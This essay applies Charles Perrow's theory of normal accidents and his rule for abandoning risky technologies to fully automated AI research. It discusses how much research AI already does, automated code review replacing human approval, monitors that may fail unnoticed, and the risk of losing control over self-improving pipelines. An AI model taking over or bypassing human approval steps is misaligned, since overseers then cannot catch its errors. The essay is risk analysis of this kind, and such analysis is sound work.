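# Should fully automated AI research be abandoned or restricted? Charles Perrow's rule for technologies with catastrophic potential

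## Normal accidents and automated AI research

A normal accident is one in which several failures, often small, interact in a way nobody anticipated. The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the term in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear power plants, chemical plants, aircraft, ships and other systems whose failures can kill many people at once. Perrow argued that some of these systems will have such accidents however carefully people run them. He thought society should abandon a technology if these accidents could be catastrophic and its benefits did not justify that risk.

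In automated AI research, AI systems choose, code, run and judge experiments, and train new models. The leading AI companies already do part of their research this way and intend to do more. Perrow died in 2019 and did not write about automated AI research. Applying his theory to it is therefore an inference, which holds only as far as the research resembles the systems he studied.

### Three Mile Island

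Perrow came to the subject in 1979, when he was asked for a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Until then he had explained organisations largely by who held power in them, but he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) that he quickly decided this accident needed a different explanation.

The plant's second reactor had two loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carried heat from the core to a heat exchanger, where it turned water in the secondary loop into steam that drove the turbine. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book for a course at Ohio University, divides the accident of 28 March 1979 into four failures.

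The accident began in the secondary loop, perhaps when a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the loop's water. The leak probably caused a false signal that stopped two pumps. The turbine shut down, and the loop stopped removing heat from the core. Emergency pumps started as designed, but they were pushing against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running, but a repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have revealed the closed valves. Eight minutes passed before anyone found the problem.

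Temperature and pressure in the reactor rose. Control rods went in automatically and stopped the chain reaction, though fission products keep giving off heat long afterward. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. The valve's indicator light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and 32,000 gallons of radioactive coolant drained away.

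All four failures (the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light) occurred within thirteen seconds. The operators then made matters worse, for good reasons. High-pressure pumps had begun to flood the core with cold water, and a gauge showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that cushions shocks in the pipes. If the tank fills completely with water, a shock can burst a pipe, so the operators followed standard procedure and cut back the flow of cold water. This would have been sensible if the relief valve had been shut, as the panel led them to believe. But the valve was open, so they were reducing the supply of water to a core that was losing it. Part of the core melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel cladding later exploded inside the containment building, at about half the pressure its designers had allowed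 for.

### System accidents, complexity and coupling

Perrow's 1984 book distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence the designers anticipated. In a system accident, or normal accident, two or more failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. The distinction depends on how the failures connect, not on how much damage they do. A dam that bursts because its wall has cracked may drown a town and still be a component failure accident, because the danger of a cracked wall is well known. Three Mile Island was a system accident because nobody there had planned for a leaking seal, a forgotten pair of valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading light all at once.

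Two properties make a system prone to accidents of this sort. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which its parts can affect each other in unplanned, hidden or poorly understood ways. In a reactor, a fault in water purification can lead to a pressure problem in the core. The operators cannot see into the core, so they have to work out what is happening from instruments, which may also have failed.

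Tight coupling means that a system has no slack, delay or alternative routes, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Whether a failure counts as fast depends on how quickly people can think, and thirteen seconds is too short for control room operators to form a theory of what has gone wrong.

Complexity and tight coupling are each easier to manage alone. Perrow regarded universities as complex but loosely coupled: unexpected things happen often, but there is usually a term or two to sort them out. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its engineers can foresee how a failure would unfold and build safeguards to stop it. When a system has both properties, its operators face failures they do not understand and have no time to figure out.

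Perrow noted that operators facing ambiguous readings have to make a provisional guess and act on it. *Book Review Normal Accidents* explains that if the first few results fit the guess, operators tend to forget that it was a guess, and later readings that contradict it seem mysterious when they should serve as a warning. When investigators blame operators for most of the accidents in an industry, Perrow suspected that the design had given the operators an impossible job. He also doubted that better management could fully solve the problem. Unpredictable interactions call for operators who are free to act quickly on their own judgement, while tight coupling calls for central control, because one operator's actions immediately affect the others. An organisation that is good at one of these tends to be bad at the other.

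Perrow called accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. He compared them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once. A clean safety record is therefore reassuring only if it is long. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the world's power reactors had operated for about 500 reactor-years, but fewer than 35 of those years came from reactors as large as the one that failed.

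Not every disaster in a complex system is a normal accident. Perrow reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He excluded the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The utility that ran Fukushima eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, trained its workers poorly and evaded regulations. He thought complexity and coupling had made both disasters worse but had not caused them. By the same standard, a careless company's loss of control over its AI research would not be a normal accident. Anyone applying the theory to AI needs to test whether a careful company would sooner or later have an accident too.

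Complexity and coupling determine only whether system accidents will happen. How much those accidents matter depends on catastrophic potential, the harm an accident could do, above all to bystanders and future generations. Perrow decided which technologies to abandon, restrict or tolerate by weighing their catastrophic potential and what society would lose without them.

### What AI research consists of

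A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training uses large amounts of data and computing power to adjust those numbers until the model does well at the tasks its developers have set. The developers choose the data and the training method, then test the result, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. AI research is therefore mostly experimental.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list the tasks involved in AI research and development. It includes over sixty, in six categories that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) labels decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Suppose a team wants to know whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. They decide that the question is worth the computing time and design a comparison. They write the code and prepare the data, then train two small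 models that differ only in the mix, watching for crashes. They compare the scores, judge whether any gain is real, and report to colleagues. If the result holds up, the new mix goes into the training of the company's next large model, along with many changes that other teams have tested separately. Staff then test that model before the company uses or releases it.

AI's role in this process can vary widely. At the low end, AI assists a researcher, who asks for a piece of code or a summary of some results, checks it and carries on. This corresponds roughly to level 2 on Epoch AI's scale, which rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5. At level 2, a person still drives the work and reviews everything.

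At a higher degree of automation, AI does most steps with human approval. The researcher gives a broad instruction, such as "find out why this training run is unstable", and the system plans the work, does it and reports an answer. The researcher corrects the system along the way and decides whether to accept the result. Epoch AI calls this level 4, "leads". Between this and mere assistance is its level 3, at which AI does large chunks of a task under close direction.

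In a fully automated pipeline, no step towards the next model needs a human researcher. Epoch AI's level 5, "autonomous", is the equivalent for a single task. If AI systems did fifty-nine of sixty necessary tasks alone and a person still had to decide which results to trust, the pipeline would not be fully automated. People might well read logs and watch charts in a fully automated pipeline, but the work would not wait for them. Epoch AI cautions that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, in which case a list of human tasks would not describe what they were doing.

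A fully automated pipeline would allow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a more capable successor. It would not guarantee this process, because the successors might be only slightly better or chips might run short.

### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI systems were increasingly integral to research at the leading companies by January 2026. The best-known company figures published since then come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). As of May, Claude models had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

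Neither number measures the share of research that AI does. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic suspected that this was too high as well. Writing code is also only part of AI research. In September, the company said that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

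Anthropic's more detailed results suggest that the remaining human work lies in setting goals, because Claude is very good at reaching a goal that somebody else has set. One recurring test asks the model to make a small training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, while by April 2026 the best Claude model made it about 52 times as fast on average. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

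Judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This sample favours Claude because the researcher had chosen badly each time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the grading model preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. A pipeline that relied on Claude's judgement in the spring of 2026 would have replaced many good decisions with worse ones.

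OpenAI's account is similar. Its research organisation uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and by mid-August 2026 it was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet among the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI says that its people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. At both companies, AI does many steps with human approval, and people still make most of the decisions about direction.

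Outsiders can check only some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of mid-July, agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

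OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes that system as working under human supervision, so the stated target falls short of a fully automated pipeline. The company also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Anthropic gives no date for the stage at which AI systems build and train models themselves. Its timeline labels that stage "20XX?", although the company warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

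The most explicit forecast is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026. The model's central quantity is *f*, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, and because AI does its share much faster, the human share limits the speed of research. Human labour is then 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive as it was before automation. Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a multiplier of between 1.33 and 2. At 99% the multiplier is 100. Faster research makes AI more efficient, which raises *f* and speeds up research again, though with diminishing returns.

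The median run of this model passes 99% in 2032. Kwa spent about fifteen hours on the work, called the inputs educated guesses and advised against putting much weight on the exact year. The result depends most on how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and on how much more capable AI must become to take over each further share of the tasks. A more important limit here is that the model cannot give a date for a fully automated pipeline, because Kwa deliberately drew the curve so that *f* approaches 100% but never reaches it. The model describes research in which people do a very small share of the work and the rest has to wait for them.

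That waiting slows the work, and Anthropic has already had a version of this problem. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they go in. Such a company has an obvious reason to hand over the remaining approvals one at a time, as AI becomes good enough at each. Three Mile Island at least had operators in the control room, though they misunderstood what was happening and had too little time. In a fully automated pipeline, no step would require a person to understand the work before it continued. Does such a pipeline belong among the technologies that Perrow would give up?

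## Perrow's rule for abandoning, restricting or tolerating a technology

In the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow considered whether to abandon, restrict or tolerate risky technologies. He thought society had more choice than people usually suppose. Early in the book, he wrote that no technological imperative obliges anyone to have nuclear power or weapons. In the closing lines, which the internet research group CAIDA quotes, he argues that people can change or abandon risky systems because elites built them.

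In the chapter, Perrow uses a chart to sort technologies into those to abandon, those to restrict, and those to tolerate and improve. He did not want to close every industry that has system accidents.

### The policy chart

The horizontal axis of the chart measures what Perrow called net catastrophic potential. *Book Review Normal Accidents* explains that this covers both system accidents and component failure accidents. The vertical axis measures the cost of alternatives, which is what society would spend or lose by getting a technology's benefits some other way or going without them. Perrow placed each technology on the chart and drew curves that divide it into three regions.

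| Region | Position on the chart | Perrow's reasoning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Society does not need these technologies and cannot afford the risk | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | Bordering that corner, with somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | Society is unlikely to do without them but could make them safer with considerable effort, or the benefits justify some risk | DNA research, some marine transport |
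| Tolerate and improve | The rest of the chart | Risks are low, alternatives are costly, or both; these systems partly correct themselves, and modest efforts would help | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety |

DNA research here means gene splicing, which was about a decade old when Perrow wrote. He ranked accidents with it alongside those with nuclear power and nuclear weapons as potentially the worst of all. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Normal Accidents Quotes*, he complains that researchers' haste for prizes and profits had led them to drop even the most elementary safeguards. Yet he put DNA research among the technologies to restrict rather than abandon. If its catastrophic potential was close to that of nuclear power, he must have treated the two differently mostly because of the alternatives available. Gene splicing promised benefits that would be hard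 to get any other way, whereas Perrow thought solar power or coal could replace reactors.

This is the placement of Perrow's most like automated AI research. It concerns research whose worst possible accident had never happened, and much of whose benefit was still only expected. Perrow evidently did not think enormous catastrophic potential was enough to condemn a technology.

Perrow also did not think that complexity and tight coupling were enough to justify abandoning or restricting a technology. Chemical plants have both, but he chose to tolerate them. He expected their accidents to kill hundreds of bystanders at most, whereas a nuclear accident might kill thousands or millions. The record up to then supported him. The deadliest chemical plant accident he lists in the book extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) is a 1921 explosion in Germany that killed 550 people.

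Air traffic control is an example of what Perrow meant by improvement, as it was once more complex and more tightly coupled. Better organisation and new equipment let controllers keep aircraft further apart and confine them to narrow routes, so trouble with one aircraft was less likely to affect another. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives three remedies for a system with extensive catastrophic potential. Society can abandon it, scale it back sharply so that an accident does less harm, or redesign it completely so that failures interact less and spread more slowly.

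### Whose deaths count

Perrow sorted accident victims into four classes. First-party victims operate the system or work on the site. Second-party victims use the system or have business with it but do not control it, such as a ship's passengers or a driver delivering to a chemical plant. They usually have some choice about the risk, though someone who badly needs a job may not feel free to refuse a risky one. Third-party victims are bystanders, such as people in a house that an aircraft hits. Fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations, whom radiation or toxic chemicals may harm long after the accident.

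Perrow argued that the number of people at risk rises steeply from the first class to the fourth, while their compensation for the risk falls and less is known about the dangers they face. Future generations may bear much of the burden of an accident without having benefited from the technology.

What counts as a catastrophe on Perrow's chart depends on the class of victim. He left out first-party victims. For second-party victims, mostly passengers, he set the threshold at about 100 deaths and said that 200 would not have changed his analysis. For bystanders and future generations, he ranked technologies by whether an accident might kill hundreds, thousands or millions, without setting a threshold.

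Because Perrow leaves out operators, whom he classes as first-party victims, mining counts as a low-catastrophe industry however many miners it kills. He wanted to isolate the risks that some people impose on others, and he thought that workers' deaths were a separate problem. In an AI company, the first-party victims would be its staff and the second-party victims its customers, so an accident that spread beyond both groups would weigh most on his chart.

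### The argument for abandonment

Perrow argued from case histories and the chart, and never reduced the rule to a formal argument. Put in that form, the case for abandoning a technology has four premises:

1. The system is interactively complex and tightly coupled, so accidents are inevitable.
2. An accident could be catastrophic.
3. No design or form of organisation removes this danger.
4. The benefits are too small to justify the danger, or society can get them in another way.

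Therefore, society should abandon the technology.

"Inevitable" in the first premise means inevitable in the long run, even if the risk in any given year looks small. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* years without an accident is then 0.99ⁿ. The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 50% over 70 years, roughly a human lifetime, and about 87% over 200 years.

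The number of installations matters as much as the number of years. A hundred plants that each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident give the whole industry a yearly chance of about 1%. In AI research the natural unit might be the training of a new model. If each new model carried a 1% chance of a serious accident, and an automated pipeline produced one every month, the even bet would come after less than six years. (The 1% is purely illustrative, and nobody has measured such a figure.)

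This arithmetic assumes that the yearly chance never falls. If it starts at 1% and engineers halve it every ten years, the chance of an accident is only about 18%, however long the technology lasts. The first premise therefore depends on the third, because accidents are inevitable only if the people running the system cannot keep reducing the risk. Perrow and rival safety theorists have long disputed whether they can.

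Another gap lies between the first premise and the second, because a catastrophe need not be inevitable even if accidents are inevitable and one could be catastrophic. In December 1984, the year *Normal Accidents* came out, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas that killed thousands of people. According to *Accidents, Normal*, a disaster on that scale needs more than a release. It also needs the wrong wind direction or a spark, a population living nearby without warning, and a poor emergency response. The United States government later counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that could have been as bad as Bhopal, but none was, because the other conditions were missing. If only one serious accident in twenty became a catastrophe, a technology with a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident would take about 1,400 years to reach a 50% chance of a catastrophe, instead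 of the 69 years it would take if every one did.

Perrow could fairly reply that wind direction is luck, not a safety measure. But his argument for abandonment depends on estimating how often luck will hold, and nobody has such an estimate for a new technology.

Perrow later supplied a test for the third premise. In 2012, he described safer systems as modular, meaning that they consist of separate units, so that a failure in one does not bring down the others and engineers can test each by itself. He thought society should abandon existing nuclear plants because nobody could break them up in this way. The case for redesigning or restricting a technology, rather than abandoning it, is stronger if it can be broken up.

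The fourth premise is a comparison that includes a value judgement. Perrow accepted that giving up nuclear power would cause serious economic dislocation, but he thought this might still be better than an accident that contaminated a populated part of the earth.

### Two technologies with equal expected deaths

Perrow's rule departs from ordinary risk analysis most clearly when two technologies kill the same number of people on average. Suppose technology A kills 100 people every year, each in a separate accident. Technology B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people at once, and otherwise kills nobody.

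The expected number of deaths is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For A this is 1 × 100 a year, and for B it is 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 a year. Both therefore have 100 expected deaths a year, or 7,000 over 70 years. An analyst who looks only at expected values will regard them as equally dangerous.

Over those 70 years, A kills 7,000 people, while B has a 99.3% chance of killing nobody and a 0.7% chance of killing at least a million. On Perrow's chart, A is far to the left, among the technologies to tolerate and improve, and B is far to the right. If B's benefits are easy to get in other ways, society should abandon it.

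One of his reasons is the effect on survivors. *Book Review Normal Accidents* compares 50 people who die in traffic accidents across a state over a holiday weekend with 50 who die in a town of 100 people downwind of a nuclear plant. A standard risk assessment counts 50 deaths in each case. People bereaved by the traffic accidents still have neighbours, schools and employers, but the town has lost half its people and may be unable to continue as a town.

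The estimate that B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year would also be hard to check. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year. B would still have a 93% chance of getting through 70 years without an accident, compared with 99.3% if the estimate were right, so 70 years of safe operation would barely help anyone tell which figure was correct. With A, a single year's deaths would show whether the estimate was about right. They would also give investigators a hundred accidents to learn from, whereas B's operators might learn nothing until an accident killed a million people. Being able to learn from frequent accidents, as with A, is roughly what Perrow meant when he called the technologies in his third region self-correcting.

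A defender of expected value can accept part of this. Someone who thinks the two estimates for B are equally likely should use their average, 5.5 in 10,000, which gives 550 expected deaths a year and makes B much worse than A. So distrust of small probabilities is no reason to give up expected value altogether. Perrow's remaining objection is that a million deaths at once are worse than a million scattered ones, and anyone who thinks each death counts the same will reject it.

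That view can also lead to more deaths. Suppose excellent evidence showed that B's yearly chance was 1 in 20,000, which would lower its expected deaths to 50 a year. Someone who still preferred A would be accepting 50 extra deaths a year, on average, to avoid the possibility of a single enormous loss. Perrow's placement of highway traffic shows that he was willing to accept such a trade. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, far more than nuclear power ever has, yet he put highway safety among the things to tolerate and improve.

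### Cost-benefit analysis, precaution and maximin

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a technology's expected benefits and harms, usually in money, and approves the technology if the benefits are greater. Perrow intensely disliked it. He accused its practitioners of treating the dollar as "the ultimate solvent of all things social", and said that formal risk assessment too often supports what elites already want to do. His own rule still weighs costs against benefits, since one axis of the chart is a cost. Unlike the analysts, he asks who bears the harm, gives extra weight to large accidents, and declines to base a decision on a calculated probability.

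The early space shuttle programme illustrates the trouble with calculated probabilities. Its managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000 or less, while engineers and technicians who worked closely with the equipment put it at 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. A cost-benefit analysis based on the managers' figure would give an expected loss at least 500 times smaller than one based on the engineers'. The destruction of *Challenger* in 1986 made the disagreement public.

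Perrow also drew on a survey in which experts and members of the public rated thirty risky activities. The two groups agreed fairly well on which activities were voluntary, familiar or potentially catastrophic, but disagreed about which were riskiest overall. The experts' rankings followed the death statistics, while the public gave much more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations. Many risk assessors saw this as a mistake that education could correct, but Perrow defended it as a form of "social and cultural rationality", the ordinary reasoning by which most people live. He went further and argued that society should avoid a technology that arouses even mistaken fears, because the fears themselves are real. This is hard to accept as it stands, since any sufficiently widespread rumour would then be enough to rule out a safe technology.

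Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, society should regulate an activity that might threaten health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that this version forbids everything, including regulation. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more fossil fuel, which also threatens health and the climate, so the principle rules out both keeping the reactors and closing them. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also consider the harm and expense that precautions cause.

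Perrow's rule partly avoids this objection because its vertical axis requires a comparison with the alternatives. To avoid it fully, the rule must count the alternatives' dangers, as well as their price, as part of their cost.

Maximin tells a decision-maker to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. It always selects technology A over technology B, whose worst outcome is worse, even if B's chance of disaster is one in a billion. A person who followed it consistently could hardly cross a road to buy bread, because they might be killed. Perrow's rule is less severe. He estimated that an accident in DNA research could be about as bad as a nuclear one, but he was prepared to let the research continue under restrictions because of its benefits. Maximin would count those benefits only if doing without them would lead to something as bad.

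The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends maximin for cases that meet three conditions he takes from John Rawls. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic rather than merely imaginable.

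These conditions correspond closely to Perrow's premises. Failures that nobody can foresee leave analysts without reliable probabilities, catastrophic potential makes some outcomes unacceptable, and cheap alternatives mean that society gives up little by being careful. Maximin therefore recommends abandonment, in Perrow's sense, in the one corner of the chart where maximin is reasonable. Automated AI research is least likely to meet the condition that society gives up little by being careful. Its supporters expect extraordinary benefits and care about them a great deal, so they will not agree that this condition holds.

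Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, called his approach "possibilistic", a term he took from the sociologist Lee Clarke. Possibilistic thinkers consider the worst case, because things that have never happened before happen all the time, whereas "probabilistic" thinkers estimate how likely a disaster is. The engineers who designed the Fukushima plant expected waves of no more than 10.5 feet and thought it safe on a 13-foot cliff. The wave that struck in March 2011 was between 30 and 46 feet high. A former director of the plant said afterwards that there had been no precedent, and that "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind".

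The example only partly supports possibilistic thinking. Earthquakes and tsunamis were well known on that coast, so better probabilistic analysis might have been enough. Perrow's stronger point, which he had already made about Three Mile Island, was that reactors have too short a record to show how likely a rare disaster is.

### Objections to the rule

Perrow called his placements "impressionistic". The chart has no units on either axis, and he drew the curves between the regions by judgement. This imprecision matters little for technologies at the extremes, which would stay in the same region even if their positions moved a lot. It matters more near a boundary, where someone who already favours restriction over abandonment can get that answer by shifting a technology slightly.

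Perrow had estimated that chemical accidents would normally kill bystanders in the hundreds. Within months, the gas leak at Bhopal killed about 2,000 people immediately and perhaps 8,000 more later. He could still argue that modern societies depend on chemicals too heavily to give them up, which would keep the industry in the same region of the chart. But he had underestimated the deaths, perhaps by a factor of ten, and so placed the industry too far to the left. He made this error about a large, mature industry with a long record of accidents to study, so estimates for a technology with no such record deserve much less confidence.

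Perrow's economics is also vague. He called the dislocation from abandoning nuclear power serious without estimating it or saying who would pay. He would partly defend this by saying that figures in this area give a false impression of precision. That defence works for the probability of an accident nobody has imagined, but less well for the price of replacement power stations, which economists can estimate with ordinary methods. The fourth premise depends on such estimates. He is also somewhat inconsistent in objecting to a dollar value on human life while ranking technologies largely by how many people an accident would kill.

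Nuclear weapons are hard to place on either axis of Perrow's chart. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, points out that Perrow thought the weapons' complexity gave some protection, because so many parts have to work that an accidental catastrophe is unlikely. On this view, complexity makes small accidents more likely but the largest one less likely. Their position on the vertical axis is also contentious, because people who believe nuclear deterrence has prevented wars will think giving the weapons up would be very harmful, and the chart can't settle whether they are right.

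A more basic objection is that the rule leaves out the harm an industry does every day when everything is working properly. Perrow was writing about accidents, so he excluded this harm, which he called run-of-the-mill pollution. He suggested "safe coal-fired plants" as a replacement for nuclear power and said no catastrophic potential flowed from them. Coal smoke causes disease over many years and carbon dioxide warms the climate, but neither is an accident, so neither appears on the chart's horizontal axis. A careful user of the chart could count them as part of the cost of replacing nuclear power, but Perrow gave them only a few pages. By 2012 he was working on global warming, which he called the "last catastrophe".

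The same exclusion applies to AI. If automated research put people out of work, or gave one company overwhelming power, while operating as its owners intended, that would not be an accident under Perrow's rule, and neither would deliberate misuse. There may be good arguments for limits on those grounds, but they could not rely on Perrow's rule.

### Perrow's restatement after Fukushima

Three weeks after the Fukushima disaster, Perrow was still writing mostly about how to live with nuclear plants. He argued that since the world had them, it should at least take worst cases seriously and try much harder to prevent failures. He also suggested spreading reactors out, which amounts to a restriction and would have reduced the danger at Fukushima Daiichi at a small economic cost. The plant had six reactors on one site, so a single loss of power could disable them all, and high radiation from one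 could keep workers away from the rest.

In November 2011, Perrow restated the full rule for a general audience in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He granted that regulation, design, training and attention to warnings could always do more to prevent serious accidents, but he thought that recent history was full of failed regulation and ignored warnings. Even the best efforts, in his view, would leave some possibility of catastrophe. He concluded that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist", because no amount of human effort can make them safe.

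The chart is a more defensible form of the rule than the article's short version, which contains the first three premises but omits the cost of alternatives. Read literally, the short version would mean condemning a technology whatever its benefits, which Perrow had declined to do with DNA research in 1984.

Perrow still recommended abandoning nuclear plants after he had decided that Fukushima was not a normal accident. The two positions are consistent because the horizontal axis of his chart includes component failure accidents, many of which come from carelessness, as well as system accidents. The four-premise argument, which shows why even careful operators would eventually fail, is therefore only one reason to abandon a technology. A technology might also belong in the chart's abandonment corner because its operators are unlikely to stay careful under commercial pressure.

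A company's carelessness would therefore still count against automated AI research on the chart, but it would be weaker evidence than a system accident, because better management or regulation might fix it. The claim that nothing would fix it depends on the first premise, and therefore on how the parts of a research pipeline affect one another and how much time people would have to step in.

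## Whether an automated research pipeline is complex and tightly coupled

Perrow's second chart sorts systems by how they fail. One axis runs from linear interactions, which people expect and can see, to complex ones, and the other runs from loose to tight coupling. The version in *Accidents, Normal* places nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the complex and tightly coupled corner. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, and most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled. Research and development firms, like universities, are complex but loosely coupled, so surprises are common but seldom spread.

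This counts against the first premise of the case for abandonment. When an AI experiment fails for no obvious reason, someone can spend a week finding out why while the rest of the company keeps working. If that remains true after automation, AI research is not prone to system accidents in Perrow's sense, however powerful the models become.

However, Perrow put DNA research in the dangerous corner of the chart, which is awkward because it is research too. He was presumably thinking of the organisms more than the firms. A laboratory can delay its own work, but it cannot stop an escaped microbe from reproducing. An automated pipeline might be loosely coupled like the firm or tightly coupled like the microbe, depending on how much of its work still waits for people.

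Perrow also thought that most systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled had found ways to reduce their complexity or coupling, as air traffic control did. Automating AI research would instead make a loosely coupled system more tightly coupled.

### Earlier applications of the theory to AI

Researchers have applied Perrow's ideas to AI since at least 2018, mainly to AI in use rather than AI research, and they have disagreed about coupling. In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) argued that many AI systems were both opaque and tightly coupled, because they interact faster than a human supervisor can follow. He added that automatic monitors and tripwires can make matters worse, since they too may fail unnoticed. He made an exception for cases where a human organisation has to act on the AI's output. For example, a court that uses an algorithm to help with sentencing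 still works at its usual pace, which gives people time to notice errors. This exception covers AI research with human approval but would not cover a fully automated pipeline.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argued that whether people can step in before an accident depends on four things an inspector could check: the delay between an AI's output and its effect, how much of the system's state people can observe, how often and how closely they look, and whether they can correct a problem once they find it. They also warned that operators of automated systems become less attentive and understand the system less well.

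In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart. They judged the models of the time complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change, and mentioned that some developers already used one model's output as the reward when training the next. Their reason for calling AI loosely coupled is now much weaker. At Anthropic, for example, Claude reviews code that Claude has written.

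### Marks of complexity

Perrow listed features that mark a system as complex or tightly coupled. Applying them to AI research is an inference that needs some care, because he did not equate complexity with sophistication. According to the extracts in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, he considered the production of F-16 fighters linear, though far from simple. Even the most complex systems consist mostly of linear interactions, with a few complex ones. The size of an AI model is therefore not evidence of whether the research pipeline is complex in Perrow's sense.

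One mark of a complex system is that unrelated parts are close together. Perrow's example is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The tear happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Unrelated experiments in an AI company are close in a similar way, because they run on the same computers, read the same stored data and install software from the same servers. This is already true of human-led research, but automation puts many more agents on those machines, all able to write to them.

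Automation probably makes the most difference to shared failure points, which Perrow called common-mode connections. Human researchers also depend on shared tests and shared starting models, but they bring different habits and suspicions to them. In a fully automated pipeline, the systems that design an experiment, write its code and judge its result may all be copies of one model. A blind spot in that model would then affect all three steps, so agreement among the copies would be very weak evidence that the result is correct.

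Human-led and fully automated AI research both have feedback loops, since companies already use models to help build later ones. When people lead the research, the loop is slow and involves many people. In a fully automated pipeline, it runs without them, so a mistake in one model can enter the data, code or scores that shape the next.

Automation's effect on interacting controls is harder to judge. A training run has many settings, including the data mix, the rules for rewarding answers and the agents' permissions, and changes that work well separately may work badly together. Automation would probably mean more changes at once. But AI systems might also test combinations that no human team would have the patience to try, so in this respect automation could make the research less complex.

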